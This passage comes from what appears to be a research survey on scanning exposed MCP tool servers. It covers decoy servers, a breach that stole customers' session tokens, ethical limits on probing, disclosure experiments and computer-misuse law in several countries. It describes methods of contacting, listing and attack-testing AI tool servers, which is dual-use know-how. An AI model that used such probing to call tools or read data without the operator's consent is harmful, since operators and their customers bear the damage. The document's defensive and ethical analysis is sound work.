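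Decoys also miss attacks that depend on a real organization and its users. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) describes an attack on a tool server that the German web host Mittwald ran for its customers. The attacker used a flaw in the server to read customers' session tokens, which keep a user logged in, and compromised 56 customer projects. An anonymous decoy has no customers whose tokens could be stolen. The server presumably required a login, in which case a survey of missing authentication would have counted it as protected.

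The choice of decoy affects the results too. In *Descriptor* (2026), a dataset collected from cloud decoys over 72 hours, each type of decoy software attracted attacks on different protocols. Bodolay's *Finding Signal in the Noise* (2026) says that hardware and network design can also change the results significantly. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* recommends spreading decoys across cloud providers and regions, which helps distinguish scans of the whole internet from attacks on a chosen target.

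A visitor who recognizes a decoy may leave, or may attack the decoy software. In a test for *Rouxii* (2026), researchers disabled a decoy that imitated industrial equipment, and its log did not record the failure. A log with no new entries may therefore mean the decoy has stopped working, so the researcher should check it regularly from outside.

How long a decoy has been online matters because attackers need time to find it, and some may wait until it appears in a scan database. If Karl and colleagues had stopped after one week, they would have reported attacks on five applications instead of seven. The first attack on Grav came after almost 15 days. If a new MCP decoy draws no attacks in a short trial, that is therefore weak evidence that attackers are not interested.

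OffSeq reports that activity on the 2026 MCP decoy rose from 39 tool calls in May to 877 by mid-July. Attackers may have become more interested in MCP, or more of them may have found this server as it aged. A researcher could test which explanation is right by starting an identical decoy at a new address each month and comparing the first 30 days of each. If the newer decoys receive more attacks at the same age, interest in MCP has probably grown. If the first 30 days look alike and only the older decoys receive more attacks over time, age is the more likely cause.

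## Ethical limits: consent, harm and the duty to report

A single survey may contact thousands of real tool servers whose operators have usually not agreed to it, unlike the owner of a decoy server, who wants strangers to connect. Researchers therefore need a justification other than consent, and once they find a weakness they have to decide whom to tell.

### Consent from thousands of strangers

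Most discussions start from *The Menlo Report*, a statement of ethical principles for computer research. The US Department of Homeland Security published it in 2012 after public comment. Three of its four principles come from a 1979 guide to medical and behavioral research. Respect for persons means that people take part voluntarily, after learning the risks. Beneficence means avoiding harm where possible and weighing any remaining risk against the likely benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research, and rules out choosing subjects merely because they are convenient. The fourth principle, respect for law and public interest, requires researchers to check the law, be open about their methods and take responsibility for their actions.

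The principles apply to any research that could harm people, even if it doesn't study them directly. A scan of tool servers is research on machines, but it could still harm the customers whose records those servers hold.

Consent is the hardest requirement to meet. For *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025), Amin, Athar and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers from one European research group. One who had scanned the whole internet said that asking the administrators of about 60,000 networks for consent would have taken years. The results would also have covered only the networks whose administrators agreed.

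*The Menlo Report* accepts that an ethics board may waive consent. Under the US rules it cites, the study must involve no more than minimal risk, the waiver must not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, and the research must be impracticable without the waiver. The researcher should also inform the subjects afterwards where appropriate. A handshake probably meets these conditions. An attack test on a tool that might delete records exceeds minimal risk, so it does not qualify even if asking the operator for consent is impracticable.

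A researcher who decides not to scan avoids the risk of crashing servers, but leaves vulnerable ones undiscovered and their operators unwarned. An ethics reviewer described this dilemma to Hantke, Roth and colleagues for their 2024 study *Where Are the Red Lines?*, which examines how far researchers may go in testing other people's websites. The team interviewed five ethics committee members from two leading security conferences, ten operators and several legal experts, and then surveyed another 119 operators.

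The five reviewers weighed harms against benefits but also treated respect for some rights, such as privacy, as a duty. They disagreed about the limits. One named three absolute limits: sending random input to see what breaks, deliberately damaging a business, and extracting personal information. All five agreed that altering another user's data would be unacceptable. But one would accept storing a test script on a website, where it runs in visitors' browsers, if no other method could answer the question and the benefits outweighed the harm.

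### What website operators accept

The survey asked operators how comfortable they would be with researchers carrying out several described scenarios on their servers. The percentages below are shares of all 119 respondents and include "somewhat" answers.

| Scenario | Comfortable | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Academic scans in general | 57.9% | 32.7% |
| A timed database test, which makes a vulnerable database pause | 69.7% | 22.7% |
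| The same flaw used to read the database's structure | 37.8% | 29.6% |
| Looking for files left public by mistake | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Reading another user's record | 66.4% | 22.7% |
| Altering another user's record | 27.7% | 42.9% |
| A malformed request that accidentally crashes the server | 54.6% | 37.8% |
| A stored script that runs in visitors' browsers | 39.5% | 49.6% |

Respondents who objected to reading a record were not asked about altering one. Of the roughly 92 who were asked, 36 percent were comfortable with altering a record.

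The operators seem to have judged each test more by its effects than by its technique. More of them accepted the timed database test than accepted scanning in general, even though the timed test is an attack test, which is the highest level of contact. Reading and altering a record use much the same method, but fewer than half as many operators accepted altering a record as accepted reading one.

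These numbers are a very uncertain guide to other operators. Hantke and colleagues sent 200,000 emails to the standard "webmaster" addresses of popular websites, and 159,009 bounced. The 119 answers therefore came from about 41,000 delivered emails, a response rate of 0.3 percent. If the 119 were a random sample, the 57.9 percent would have a 95 percent confidence interval of about 49 to 67 percent. But the respondents chose to take part, and the researchers suspect that security-aware operators were more likely to do so. Operators who dislike unsolicited contact from academics were probably less likely to respond. The differences between scenarios are more reliable than the percentages for each one, because the same people judged every scenario.

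Even if the survey is taken at face value, a large minority of respondents opposed every scenario. If tool-server operators shared the respondents' views, a timed database test on 414 servers would go against the wishes of about 94 operators, and the other operators' approval can't stand in for their consent.

### Why tool calls are different

A timed database test that works has a fairly predictable effect, which is to make the database wait briefly before carrying on. The same input sent to an unfamiliar tool could have side effects that the researcher never sees. One operator told Hantke and colleagues that researchers "never know what kind of business workflow you're going to trigger". The operator was talking about websites, but the concern applies even more to tools, because many of them are built to take actions.

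The scenario in which a researcher reads another user's record also assumes that the site has user accounts. All five reviewers would accept a test between the researcher's own accounts, but many open tool servers have no accounts to test with.

Requesting a tool listing is most like looking for exposed files. In both cases, the researcher asks for something anyone can get from the server and changes nothing on it. The comparison fails for a resource that contains private data, because the researcher then receives the data itself.

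The respondents also differ from many tool-server operators. They ran a median of 15 servers, and most had some security training. Six of the ten operators interviewed said securing a public service was their own responsibility. That view is reasonable for someone who knowingly runs a public website, but less so for a developer whose private server was made public by a wrong setting.

### Public service or imposed risk

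The main argument for scanning is that attackers do it anyway. An exposed server will probably receive hostile probes within days, so one more careful request adds little risk, and a researcher who finds a weakness can warn the operator. Warnings work. In an experiment reported in *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (Maass, Clement and Hollick, 2021), 48.9 percent of the website operators who were notified fixed the problem within a month, compared with 4.3 percent of those not yet notified.

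Critics point out that operators bear a risk they did not choose. Scans that looked harmless have caused damage. One researcher in Amin and colleagues' study probed a million addresses that all turned out to lead to a single misconfigured router. The router failed, and nobody could connect through it. Another described a doctoral student whose first scan cut off the internet connection of the student's own institute. Smaller costs are more common. Some companies pay an outside security team for each alarm it handles, and cloud providers may charge for the extra traffic.

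The two sides disagree partly over whether anyone can estimate the risk in advance. One interviewee thought researchers can't, and so can't weigh the risk against the benefits. Another replied, in effect, that people who insist on causing no harm at all might never do any research. Tests in a laboratory and then on a few volunteers' servers can narrow this disagreement, because they give researchers some experience on which to base an estimate.

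Attackers' scanning doesn't by itself justify scanning by researchers, just as attackers' data theft doesn't permit researchers to steal data. The justification depends on how much risk the researcher's own request adds. A handshake adds almost none, but an attack test may be the first request ever to trigger a particular flaw.

The argument is also weaker if researchers publish an alarming percentage and warn nobody, because the operators have then borne the risk without getting the main benefit. *The Menlo Report* counts benefits to society, so better public knowledge can justify a survey by itself, but only if the risk to operators is very small.

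### Whether using a scan database is passive

Researchers who use a scan database can truthfully say they contacted no servers, but it is less accurate to call their method passive. *Considerations for Performing Safe Measurement on the Internet* (Learmonth, Knodel and Grover, 2025) defines a measurement as active if it generates or changes traffic, and as passive if it only observes existing traffic. By that definition, each record in the database comes from someone else's active measurement.

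Reusing these records lets many researchers learn from one scan, which is why an interviewee in Amin and colleagues' study shares data with other research groups. But scanning companies collect records for customers to use, and a researcher who pays for them helps to fund the next scan. Some companies have also gone further than many researchers would, for example by attempting anonymous logins. A sensible test is whether the researcher could have justified making the same contact directly. It is easy to justify a handshake but much harder to justify logging in to obtain a file.

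Asking a company to rescan a particular server would be active measurement by any definition, since the request causes new traffic.

Data can also cause harm after it is collected. Pauley and McDaniel's *Understanding the Ethical Frameworks of Internet Measurement Studies* examines ten studies of internet traffic, most of which recorded whatever arrived at addresses the researchers monitored. Even this can capture ordinary users' private traffic, and publishing the senders' addresses could reveal who owns vulnerable devices. A scan database raises a similar problem. Each record may already be available to customers, but a researcher who gathers the records of weak servers into one file makes those servers much easier to attack.

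### What each rung requires

Learmonth and colleagues allow researchers to presume consent for some large measurements. Their example is a survey of the encryption versions that popular websites support, which the sites' operators would expect. They rule out presumed consent for any study that may collect sensitive or personal data. Their guidance is not a standard, and its January 2026 version was still a draft.

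Presumed consent is weakest for servers exposed by accident, which are the ones that interest researchers most. Researchers therefore have to justify sending a handshake or requesting a tool listing mainly on the grounds that the risk is low.

| Rung | Possible justification | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Registries and code | The developers published the material | Slow downloads, private reports of any live credentials |
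| 1. Scan database | No new contact, and a direct request would also be justified | A database with limited probing and an opt-out, no unnecessary personal data |
| 2. Handshake | Minimal risk, and no practical way to ask | Identification, opt-out, rate limits, monitoring |
| 3. Tool listing | The question can't be answered without tool names or descriptions | The same, plus storing only the fields needed |
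| 4. Tool call | The operator's consent, or ordinary use of a tool clearly offered to the public | Outside review, invented records, stopping at any side effect or personal data |
| 5. Attack test | The operator's consent, if a laboratory copy can't answer the question | An agreed scope, a test system, the operator watching for side effects |

#### Identification and opting out

An operator who notices a scan should be able to find out who sent it. Hantke and colleagues recommend a study website that explains the scan and has an opt-out form. Every request should include a link to the website, and looking up the scanner's address should also lead there. The scanner's addresses should stay the same throughout the study so that operators can block them. In MCP, the client's name field can also identify the study. Because some visitors have falsely claimed to be Censys, the website should list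 the scanner's real addresses.

Opt-outs protect only operators who realize they are being scanned. One interviewee told Amin and colleagues that some operators don't recognize scanning traffic, and that if it crashes their server, they restart it and report nothing. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a scan did no harm.

Someone also has to answer complaints. One interviewee advised against starting a scan at a weekend, and another tries to reply within 24 hours. Immediately stopping the scan of the complainant's network usually resolves the complaint.

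#### Rate limits

Scanners commonly spread the load by contacting every target once before contacting any of them again, as *ProtoScan* (2025), a study of internet censorship, did. This works less well for tool servers, because many hostnames can lead to one machine. Censys found 177 services at a single address, so a scanner that treats each hostname as a separate target could send that machine 177 requests in quick succession. Even a limit per address can fail, as the overloaded router shows. A safer scanner also caps the requests it sends to each hosting platform and network.

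#### Stopping rules

Hantke and colleagues recommend checking that servers remain online after a scan, pausing if one crashes, and reporting any incident in the published paper. This is difficult for tool servers because many go offline for reasons unrelated to the scan. Three days after one run, Padilla could not reach 41.6 percent of its servers.

A randomized comparison would help to distinguish crashes from normal turnover. Suppose a researcher sends a handshake to 1,000 servers, requests the tool listing from a random 500, and sends all of them another handshake the next day. If 14 percent of the servers asked for a listing have disappeared, compared with 6 percent of the others, the listing requests are very probably causing failures, because chance would rarely produce so large a gap. The researcher should set the threshold for stopping the scan before it begins, because promising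 results could make them reluctant to stop.

#### Keeping less data

Learmonth and colleagues advise researchers to assume that any data they collect may leak. If the operator consents to a tool call, a program can record whether the reply contained data or an error and then discard the content. This record is enough to estimate how many servers answer calls from strangers. Estimating how many expose sensitive systems is harder without examining some of the content, which is a reason to have the operator examine it instead.

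### Who reviews the plan

University ethics boards mostly decide whether a study involves human subjects, so they can miss risks to machines and the people who depend on them. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of encryption, closed each connection as soon as the handshake was complete. The ethics board confirmed that the study collected no personally identifiable information and so needed no human-subjects approval. That was reasonable for such a light scan, but the same reasoning could exempt an attack test that crashes a server but collects no personal data. Many of the people Amin and colleagues interviewed also felt that boards lacked the technical knowledge to spot hidden risks.

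Security conferences have reviewers who know the technology, but they see a paper only after the research is finished. Their committees also rarely recommend rejecting a paper on ethical grounds. At one leading conference in 2022, reviewers flagged 67 of 1,006 papers for ethical questions, and the committee recommended rejecting two.

Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, studied ethics review at the four leading security conferences and interviewed 20 researchers. By 2024, 22.3 percent of accepted papers contained ethics-related terms, which were largely absent in the late 2000s. In 2025, USENIX Security became the first of the four conferences to require an ethics section in every paper. It rejected more than 20 percent of first-round submissions, primarily because the section was missing, so the rate is a poor measure of how many studies were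 unethical. Some junior researchers admitted copying these sections from other papers or generating them with a language model, so a completed section isn't good evidence of careful planning either.

In their earlier study, Hantke and colleagues proposed a board that would review scans before they begin. The board would ask why no safer method would work, assign time slots so that studies don't overlap, and publish a list of approved scans with contact details. In their survey, 84 of the 119 operators were comfortable with scans approved this way, up from 69 for scans in general, and the number who were uncomfortable fell from 39 to 15. Part of this change may come from asking the second question just after describing the proposal. Respondents preferred a nonprofit or hacker organization to a government agency as the reviewer.

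Researchers might not use such a board. A senior interviewee in the 2026 study recalled a service that answered ethics questions before submission and closed partly because few people were interested. Conference rules also don't apply to everyone who scans tool servers. Three of the five MCP surveys came from companies and one from an independent researcher, and they may never submit their work to an academic conference. A public list of approved scans could still influence them if operators and hosting platforms began to block scanners that were not on it.

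### Whom to tell

A researcher who finds a serious weakness should normally tell the operator, but a tool server's replies may not identify who that is. A registry entry or code repository can lead to the developer, and the hostname may belong to a company with a security contact. If these leads fail, *The Menlo Report* suggests notifying service providers that have the authority and ability to reduce the harm. For a tool server, this usually means the hosting platform. The researcher should ask the platform to forward the warning rather than suspend the server, because suspension could harm people who rely on it. Contacting the operator through the server's own messaging tool would require a tool call, and the message might go to someone else.

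Maass and colleagues provide the best evidence on how to send a warning. In 2018, they found German websites that exposed files such as database backups, source code and technical information pages. They looked up the operators' contact details by hand and randomly assigned each operator to receive an email, a letter or, for the first month, nothing. About half of the messages also described a possible attack.

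| Group | Operators | Fixed within a month |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 275 | 39.3% |
| Email with attack description | 280 | 40.4% |
| Letter | 287 | 64.3% |
| Letter with attack description | 213 | 51.9% |
| No message | 304 | 4.3% |

Overall, 59.0 percent of the operators who received letters fixed the problem, compared with 40.0 percent of those who received emails. Maass and colleagues suggest that people trust letters more and that spam filters stopped some emails. They could not explain why describing an attack made letters less effective. The drop is probably too large to be due to chance, but it appeared only for the technical information pages, which are often a minor problem.

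Only 1.7 percent of the emails sent to addresses looked up by hand bounced, compared with nearly 80 percent in the survey that used standard webmaster addresses. The lookup may not explain the whole gap, because the two mailings differed in other ways. German law also requires websites to publish a working contact address. Tool servers have no equivalent rule, so the result for letters may not carry over to a server whose operator has no known name or postal address.

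Postage costs need not prevent a large campaign. Sending 500 letters cost about €400 and took five hours. At that rate, writing to the operators of all 3,233 open servers in Zhou and colleagues' survey would cost around €2,600 and take 32 hours, though finding the addresses would take far longer. But *You Get What You Sample* (2026), a study of web security that sent no attack input to servers, found about 100,000 domains with at least one issue. Letters to all of them would cost about €80,000, so a researcher might have to start with the most dangerous cases.

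Recipients also need a way to check that a warning is genuine. Nine people in the German study phoned the university, even though the messages gave no number. Each message linked to a private page where the operator could see the problem and request another scan, and 192 operators did so. This is a good model for tool servers, because the operator chooses when the new scan happens.

Maass and colleagues waited a month before telling the control group about the problems. The delay let them show that the warnings worked, and it was easier to defend because most of the problems were minor. It would be much harder to justify for an open server that holds customer records. A server that may vanish within days also calls for a warning as soon as the researcher confirms the problem.

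A password or API key exposed by a server may still work elsewhere after the server disappears. Kraishan found a few apparently live credentials in public code and reported them to the hosting platform and the companies that had issued them. An issuer can cancel a key even if nobody can find the person who leaked it. The researcher should not test the key before reporting it, since a successful test would mean using someone else's account.

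### Publishing totals without a target list

Learmonth and colleagues say that researchers should publish information about vulnerabilities and fixes when they can't contact the people affected. *The Menlo Report* warns that attackers may act on such information faster than others can fix the flaws. For tool servers, a reasonable compromise is to publish the type of flaw, the affected software and the fix, but not the servers' addresses. Even this can help attackers if no fix exists, so the researcher may need to give only general advice at first.

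Kraishan's census reports totals and names no server, maintainer or repository. Its public dataset replaces each server's identity with a salted hash, meaning that a random value, the salt, is added before hashing. An unsalted hash is hard to reverse directly, but the registry had only 21,643 server names, so anyone could hash them all and look for matches. The salt prevents this if the researcher keeps it secret. Hashing IPv4 addresses without a secret salt would also give little protection, because a computer can try all four billion.

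Other columns in a published dataset can still reveal a server. If a row gives a project's exact number of GitHub stars and creation date, a reader may find the only project that matches. A full tool description reveals even more, because a reader can search for its wording in a scan database. Kraishan shortened the evidence strings and withheld rows with live credentials until the owners had dealt with them. Researchers can also group exact numbers into ranges and merge very small categories, such as one that contains only a country's single payroll server.

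Publishing the search method also requires care. *You Get What You Sample* describes the risk of publishing its general sampling strategies as negligible. But an exact query that finds servers with a particular flaw is much more dangerous than an old list of addresses, because anyone can run it again and get current targets. Researchers can instead describe which fields they searched and what they checked, so that others can assess the method. Those who need to reproduce the count can ask for the query and the identities privately, under an agreement that limits their use.

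## Legal limits on probing another's server

A study can pass an ethics review and still break the law. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) observe in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* that many academics either ignore legal risk or assume that their ethics board has dealt with it.

The legal question is mostly whether a stranger has permission to connect to a tool server that has no login, list its tools, call one, or send an attack test. The answer differs between countries, and often between these four steps. None of the court decisions below concerns a tool server, so applying them to one requires inference. This is general information, not legal advice, and a researcher should talk to a lawyer before starting a survey.

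### Open and closed gates in the United States

The main federal law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer "without authorization", or to exceed the access one has, and obtain information by doing so. It applies to practically every computer on the internet. Someone who suffers damage or loss can also sue.

*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police sergeant who took money to look up a license plate in a police database he was allowed to use. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the CFAA, because his access covered that information and his motive was irrelevant. It called the test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a computer or a particular area of it, such as a file, folder or database.

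The Court did not settle what closes a gate. In *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, Kerr (2021) points to two footnotes. One suggests that the test is authentication, meaning whether the user's credentials let them in. The other leaves open whether limits in contracts and policies count as well as technical ones. A tool server that returns a 401 error has a closed gate on either view. A server description that says "employees only" would close the gate only if written policies count.

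The leading decision on computers open to the public is the Ninth Circuit's *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022). LinkedIn told hiQ to stop collecting public LinkedIn profiles, but hiQ continued. The court distinguished computers that are open to the public from those that require permission. It reasoned that a page anyone can open in a browser has no gate, so the phrase "without authorization" does not apply.

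This decision is narrower than people often assume. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, does not bind courts elsewhere, and they can disagree with it. The case was also at an early stage, when hiQ only had to raise "serious questions", so the court found that collecting public data was likely lawful under the CFAA but did not finally decide the point. It added that a computer with public pages may also have restricted areas, which the CFAA still protects.

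#### Applying the test to a tool server

A handshake or a request for an open tool listing is close to what hiQ did, because the researcher asks for something the server gives to everyone. But LinkedIn's members had chosen to make their profiles public, while a developer may have exposed a server by mistake. The Ninth Circuit looked for barriers to access rather than the owner's unspoken wishes, which favors the researcher. It also quoted a congressional report on a related law, under which people may treat a communication as public if the means of access are widely known and they meet no warnings, password requests or other signs that it is private. A listing full of tools for a company's payroll is arguably such a sign. The researcher sees that sign only after receiving the listing, but can still decide not to call a tool.

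Tool calls are harder to judge. Suppose a researcher calls a tool on an open server, and the tool uses a stored password to search a customer database. The researcher could argue that the server required no login and that the database accepted a valid one. A prosecutor could reply that the database did require a login, and that the researcher used someone else's. In an earlier case, the same appeals court held that a former employee who used a current employee's login had acted without authorization. That ruling helps the prosecutor, although calling a tool that is open to everyone is not quite the same as using a colleague's password.

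A Ninth Circuit decision of 4 August 2026 may affect who counts as having accessed a computer. In March, a federal court had barred Perplexity from using its AI agent to shop on Amazon for users. According to JOLT Digest, that court reasoned that Perplexity lost its right of access when Amazon withdrew permission, whatever the users had agreed to. The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to win because the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers.

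If courts extend this reasoning, a researcher who sends an AI agent to probe servers may count as the person who accessed them, even if the agent chose the requests. A stranger who calls a tool may likewise count as the person who accessed the database behind it. Both extensions are speculative, because the case concerned customers using a shop and the judges decided only who was likely to win.

Attack tests carry the most legal risk because their purpose is often to get past a check. A researcher who uses a flaw to read files outside a server's shared folders has entered an off-limits area, even if the server has no login. The law is less clear on a timed database test, because the test retrieves no records and the CFAA's main offense requires obtaining information. The CFAA has separate provisions on damage, so a test that deletes records or crashes a server could create liability even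 if the researcher obtains no information.

### What the federal charging policy leaves out

In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges for good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use the results primarily to make such systems or their users safer. Claiming to be a researcher is not enough. The department's example of bad faith is someone who finds flaws to extort the owners.

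A careful survey that only sends handshakes fits this definition well. A test that calls unfamiliar tools, which might send email or delete data, is harder to describe as "designed to avoid any harm". The word "solely" could also be a problem for a security company that scans partly to find customers.

The policy is an instruction to federal prosecutors about when to bring charges. It doesn't change the CFAA, which gives operators the right to sue, so they can still do so. Ahn and Contarino (2022) made this point in *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* within a week of the announcement. State prosecutors don't have to follow the policy, and states have their own computer crime laws. Xiao and colleagues recount that in 2021 the governor of Missouri threatened criminal action against a person who had revealed that a state website was leaking private data.

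The department can also change the policy without asking Congress. It has archived the 2022 announcement with a warning that the information may be outdated, so researchers should check the current Justice Manual (its handbook for prosecutors) before relying on the policy.

New state laws on AI are unlikely to protect security researchers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), published by the group Disclose.io in August, found that none of the ten bills it examined protects security research done with an AI model. The bills don't prohibit such research either, because they put duties on AI developers rather than researchers.

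#### What an operator could claim

In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court noted that "damage" and "loss" in the CFAA refer to technological harm, such as corrupted files. Lower courts disagree about how strictly to apply this. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which X, formerly Twitter, could not recover the cost of investigating how a research group had obtained its data, but other courts have been more generous to plaintiffs. An operator who pays a security team to investigate unexplained tool calls might therefore recover the cost in some courts but not others.

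Operators can also use older legal claims such as trespass to chattels, which is interference with someone else's movable property, including a server in some cases. In 2000 a federal court in California found that eBay was likely to win such a claim against a company that scraped its public site, even without physical harm. In 2003, in a case brought by Intel, the California Supreme Court required actual or threatened injury to the property. A probe that crashes a server could easily meet that standard, though a single handshake could hardly do so.

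### False details and terms of service

Some studies involve giving false information. A researcher might invent a company to get an account on a tool server, or have a scanner identify itself as an ordinary AI application. In the United States, this can raise issues under fraud law, which the 2022 policy on CFAA charges does not address.

The broadest federal offense is wire fraud. A prosecutor has to prove four things:

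- a deception that mattered to the victim
- an intent to defraud
- the use of interstate communications
- a scheme that would have cost the victim money or property if it had succeeded

Confidential business information can count as property, so a researcher who made no money may still risk liability for fraud. Suppose a researcher uses an invented company to get a trial account and then copies the tool listing of an internal product. The operator granted the account because of the lie, and the listing may well be confidential. In the researcher's favor, one appeals court rejected a fraud claim against undercover reporters because their only scheme was to expose bad practices.

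Giving a false client name in a handshake is probably less serious if the server would have replied to anyone. But having deceived only a machine is not a reliable defense. In a case that never reached a verdict, federal prosecutors charged the activist Aaron Swartz with wire fraud partly because he had changed his computer's network addresses while downloading articles in bulk from the academic library JSTOR.

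Xiao and colleagues advise researchers to avoid any deception that the study doesn't need, to pay the normal price for paid services, and to design tests that gain them nothing of value. For a tool-server survey, the easiest step is to give the study's real name in the handshake. The operator's consent removes most of these risks. A bug bounty program can also give permission, though often with conditions such as a long delay before publication. A graduate student on a visa has more to lose from a fraud charge than a tenured professor does.

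The Justice Department says that breaking a website's terms of service does not by itself warrant a federal charge, and the Ninth Circuit does not treat it as a CFAA violation. It can still be a breach of contract. hiQ had done well in its CFAA arguments against LinkedIn, but in November 2022 the trial court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

Courts disagree about whether terms of service bind a visitor who has no account. In two 2024 cases against the data-collection company Bright Data, one judge found that Meta's terms did not cover scraping by someone who was logged out, while another found that X's terms applied to non-users, at least those who knew about them. An operator whose server shows no terms would have little to enforce against an anonymous scan. Researchers are more likely to be bound by the terms of a hosting platform, registry or scan database where they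 have an account. Damages for breaking such terms are often close to zero, but the company can suspend the account.

### Germany: no lock, no data espionage

Under section 202a of the German criminal code, data espionage means getting around access protection to reach data not intended for the offender. A tool server with no login may have no such protection to get around. Sections 303a and 303b, which cover altering or deleting data and disrupting important data processing, apply whether or not the owner protected the system.

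In 2023, Hantke and colleagues interviewed nine German legal experts about the website tests that the researchers later described to operators. The experts mostly leaned toward considering a test legal or illegal but avoided firm answers.

| Test | The experts' view under criminal law |
|---|---|
| A timed database test | Low risk for most, as the researcher reads nothing, though a strict court might call it altering data |
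| A malformed request that crashes the server | Depends on whether the researcher expected a crash |
| Reading another user's record by changing an ID number | Probably no offense if the number is predictable, according to six of them |
| Altering another user's record | Illegal even if nothing protects the record |
| A stored script that runs in visitors' browsers | Illegal alteration of data, according to all but one |
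| Looking for well-known files left public by mistake | Probably no offense, because the files have no real barrier |

By the same reasoning, a handshake or a listing request to an open tool server is unlikely to be data espionage. Servers with hard-to-guess addresses may be an exception. Several experts thought a long random file name could count as access protection, and some developers may rely on a random path in the same way. It is unclear whether the path still protects the server once a scan database has published it.

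In Germany, a tool call that reads data probably carries less legal risk than one that writes it. A call that creates a test record changes data on someone else's machine, and the lack of a login requirement is no defense. An attack test that gets past a filter could also be data espionage. Section 202c also covers preparing for such offenses, including writing software for them, which matters to anyone who publishes an attack tool.

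One expert said that scanning other people's servers for flaws is in a "legal gray zone". Only consent from every operator would remove the doubt, and a large survey can't get that. When the study was written, no German court had published a ruling on such a scan. A prosecutor told the researchers that no well-meaning hacker had ever been sentenced in Germany, because prosecutors dropped these cases before trial. Even so, an investigation can be stressful, and the police may seize the researcher's equipment.

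In January 2024 a court in Jülich, Germany, fined a programmer €3,000 for data espionage, and a regional court upheld the conviction later that year. He had found a password in a company's software and used it to open a database of customer records. The case is a strong reason not to try credentials that a tool server reveals, although it didn't involve a mass scan.

The experts considered civil claims a bigger risk than prosecution. An operator can demand compensation for repairs, lost sales or a damaged reputation, and can ask a court to stop the scan. The researcher's good intentions barely matter in these claims. A researcher who accidentally crashes an online shop's tool server might not have committed a crime, but could still have to pay for the shop's lost sales.

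Hantke and colleagues note that Germany's justice ministry proposed protecting researchers by changing section 202a but did not mention section 303, which their experts thought equally important. The ministry published a draft law in November 2024, but the government collapsed before parliament could pass it. Anyone planning to scan German servers should check whether a later government has revived the draft, and whether any revived version covers altered data.

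### United Kingdom: an offense without a lock

Parliament passed the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* to protect computer material against unauthorized access and modification. Under section 1, it is an offense to make a computer perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorized and the person knows this. The offense applies even if the data has no special protection. Access is unauthorized if the person has no right to control access and no consent from anyone who has that right.

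The operator of a public weather server has presumably consented to strangers using it, but someone who exposed a private server by accident has not. A case involving the private server would depend on what the researcher knew. A researcher whose published plan is to look for accidentally exposed servers may find it hard to claim they thought the owners had consented. The legality of even a handshake or a listing request is therefore less certain in Britain than in Germany. Attack tests can also fall under section 3, which covers unauthorized acts that impair a computer, including reckless ones.

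The Act has no defense for security research. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised one in December 2025, but he said in a written answer on 23 February 2026 that the government was still reviewing the Act (Parallel Parliament, *Cybersecurity*, 2026). The next day, opposition members of a parliamentary committee pressed for formal reviews of the Act, including a review of whether it needs such a defense (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). In May the government included reform of the Act in its planned National Security Bill, according to Computer Weekly.

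The details that leaked that month disappointed many researchers. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, based on people briefed on the proposals, reported that the defense would:

- apply only to scanning internet-facing systems
- require researchers to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability
- require them to do the work personally
- cover only British nationals with a particular professional accreditation, which about 300 people then held

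Those 300 are about 0.4 percent of the country's cybersecurity workforce. The defense might cover a handshake and perhaps a tool listing. But if an open listing counts as a vulnerability, the researcher would have to stop there and could not learn whether tool calls were open too. The proposals also did not address AI agents, which is a problem for a rule requiring people to do the testing themselves.

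A statutory defense helps only someone already charged with a crime, and it would not necessarily prevent a civil claim. The Home Office said in May that it was still refining the plans, so researchers should check what Parliament has passed before relying on them.

### Countries that protect researchers

British industry groups told The Record that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws than Britain. Given what the German experts said, being less restrictive than Britain is a low standard. Portugal, Belgium and the Netherlands offer clearer protection, but each attaches conditions.

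Portugal amended its cybercrime law in December 2025 (Decree-Law 125/2025) so that some research in the public interest is no longer punishable. Researchers must aim only to find and report flaws, do no more than necessary, and avoid disrupting services or changing data. They must report each flaw promptly to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity center, and delete the data they obtained within ten days of the flaw being fixed. The law prohibits some techniques, including denial-of-service attacks and phishing.

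Belgium has had a similar rule since 2023. Researchers must not intend harm, must do no more than is needed to confirm the flaw, and must report it quickly to the organization and the national cybersecurity center. They may not publish it without the center's agreement. In the Netherlands, the protection comes mainly from prosecution policy. Dutch prosecutors consider whether the researcher served an important public interest, acted proportionately, and could have used a less intrusive method. Like the American policy, the Dutch policy does not stop an operator from suing.

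These rules suit a person who finds and reports one flaw better than they suit a large survey. A researcher who lists the tools of thousands of servers and publishes only percentages may not meet a duty to report each flaw. Researchers who want the protection should plan for the reports from the start. None of the three countries clearly permits an attack test that could change data, and Portugal's conditions exclude it.

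### Personal data in listings and replies

In the European Union, data protection law can apply even if the scan is legal. A tool listing may contain a developer's name or email address, and a reply to a tool call may contain customer records. Experts interviewed by Hantke and colleagues pointed out that an IP address can also be personal data. This matters most for tool servers on home connections and laptops, whose addresses may identify one person.

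The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for collecting or storing such data. Article 89 lets countries relax some rules for scientific research if researchers use safeguards, such as collecting as little data as possible. The experts stressed that researchers still have to justify the intrusion. They accepted this argument for some tests but doubted it for the stored script, which would have collected ordinary visitors' IP addresses.

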